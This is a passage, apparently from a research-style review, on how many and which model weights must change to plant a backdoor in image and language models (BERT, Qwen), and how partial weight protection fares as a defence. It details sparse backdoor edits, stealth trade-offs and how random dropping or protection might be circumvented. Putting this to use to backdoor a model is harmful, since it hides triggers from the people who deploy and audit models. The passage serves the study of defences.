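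|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 100 | 90.53 | 100 | 94.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 913 | 100 | 83.54 | 0.88 | 94.45 |
| Kimi-V3 | 1,052 | 100 | 85.83 | 0.94 | 80.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8,475 | 100 | 69.47 | 3.45 | 75.52 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1,179 | 1.29 | 91.60 | 0.99 | 94.75 |

On MNIST, all five edits had 100% attack success and left clean accuracy at 94.99%. Each edit changed a different number of weights, so no two changed exactly the same set, but the six weights that GPT-6 Astra changed could all be among the 8,475 that DeepSeek changed. Wang and colleagues don't compare the positions, so the experiment doesn't show that any two edits changed entirely different weights.

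The four successful ResNet-18 edits were equally effective, but their stealth varied, with clean accuracy ranging from 69% to 91%. DeepSeek's edit changed the fewest weights of the four and lowered clean accuracy the most. On Qwen, only GPT-6 Astra's edit worked, changing 119,300 weights, while Tencent Hy4 changed 11.3 million without creating the backdoor. Many different changes may work, even though most don't. Each editor returned only one model per target, so the results don't show how often a repeated attempt would succeed.

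### Unnecessary entries and ordinary fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues also created the Qwen backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned data. This changed 493 million weights, over 4,000 times as many as the successful edit, with the same 100% attack success and slightly lower clean accuracy (94.02%). But ordinary fine-tuning on clean data also changed more than 99.99% of the weights. Training changes nearly every weight, whether or not the change matters, so these counts are a poor guide to how many changes a new behaviour needs.

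The comparison also doesn't prove that the dense perturbation had unnecessary entries, because the sparse edit might use weights or directions that the fine-tuning hardly touched. To test whether entries are necessary, researchers have to remove them from the same perturbation, as Zhang and colleagues did by pruning and retraining.

DARE, a 2023 method for ordinary fine-tuning, removes entries without retraining. It sets each entry of the fine-tuning difference to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p. Let aᵢ be the first-order contribution of entry i to some output. Dropping and rescaling leaves the average total effect unchanged, with a variance of

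[p / (1 − p)] · Σaᵢ².

If a million entries contribute equally, dropping 99% of them gives a typical error of about 1% of the total effect, but if only 100 entries contribute, the typical error is about as large as the effect itself. Random dropping therefore works better for changes whose effect is spread over many weights. A backdoor concentrated in one embedding or neuron could easily lose the entries it depends on.

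Results from ordinary fine-tuning may also not carry over because an attacker often relies on contributions that cancel on ordinary inputs. Under the condition Qh = 0, for example, Σaᵢ is zero but Σaᵢ² may be large. Randomly dropping entries destroys this cancellation, so a perturbation could keep its backdoor but lose its behavioural stealth. Rescaling also makes each surviving entry 100 times as large when p is 0.99, which would exceed a tight L∞ limit and make the first-order formula unreliable.

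### Consequences for defence

Restoring every changed weight to its original value removes a planted backdoor, however many other sets of weights the attacker could have changed instead. Those other sets matter if the attacker used one to plant a second copy of the backdoor or can still write to the file.

Alternative perturbations matter most for defences that protect only part of a model. In the random-subset experiments, a million weights were free to change and the other 109 million were in effect protected. Protecting a random 99% of BERT's weights would not have stopped the backdoor, though protecting a random 99.9% apparently would have. Protecting a well-chosen set might work much better with far fewer weights, but the defender would have to choose it without knowing the trigger. Protecting only the final block of a language model would have blocked 17 of the 18 edits in the study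 by Liu and colleagues, but the editing method might then have found a solution in an earlier block, as it did once.

Tyukin and colleagues recommend removing unneeded neurons and replacing wide layers with deeper, narrower ones, which would leave fewer places for a malicious neuron. But Yu and colleagues found that their attack on robustness worked better in deeper networks, so a design that hinders one attack may make another easier.

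None of these studies measures how much supports overlap across independent runs on the same model with the same trigger. The simplest test would be to repeat dynamic surgery on BERT with different random seeds and count the weights shared by the 1,000-weight supports. A stricter test would be to exclude the weights in the first support, search for another support among the rest, and repeat until the attack fails. The number of successful rounds would give a lower limit on the number of non-overlapping supports, and comparing side effects across rounds would show whether later supports work as well as the first.
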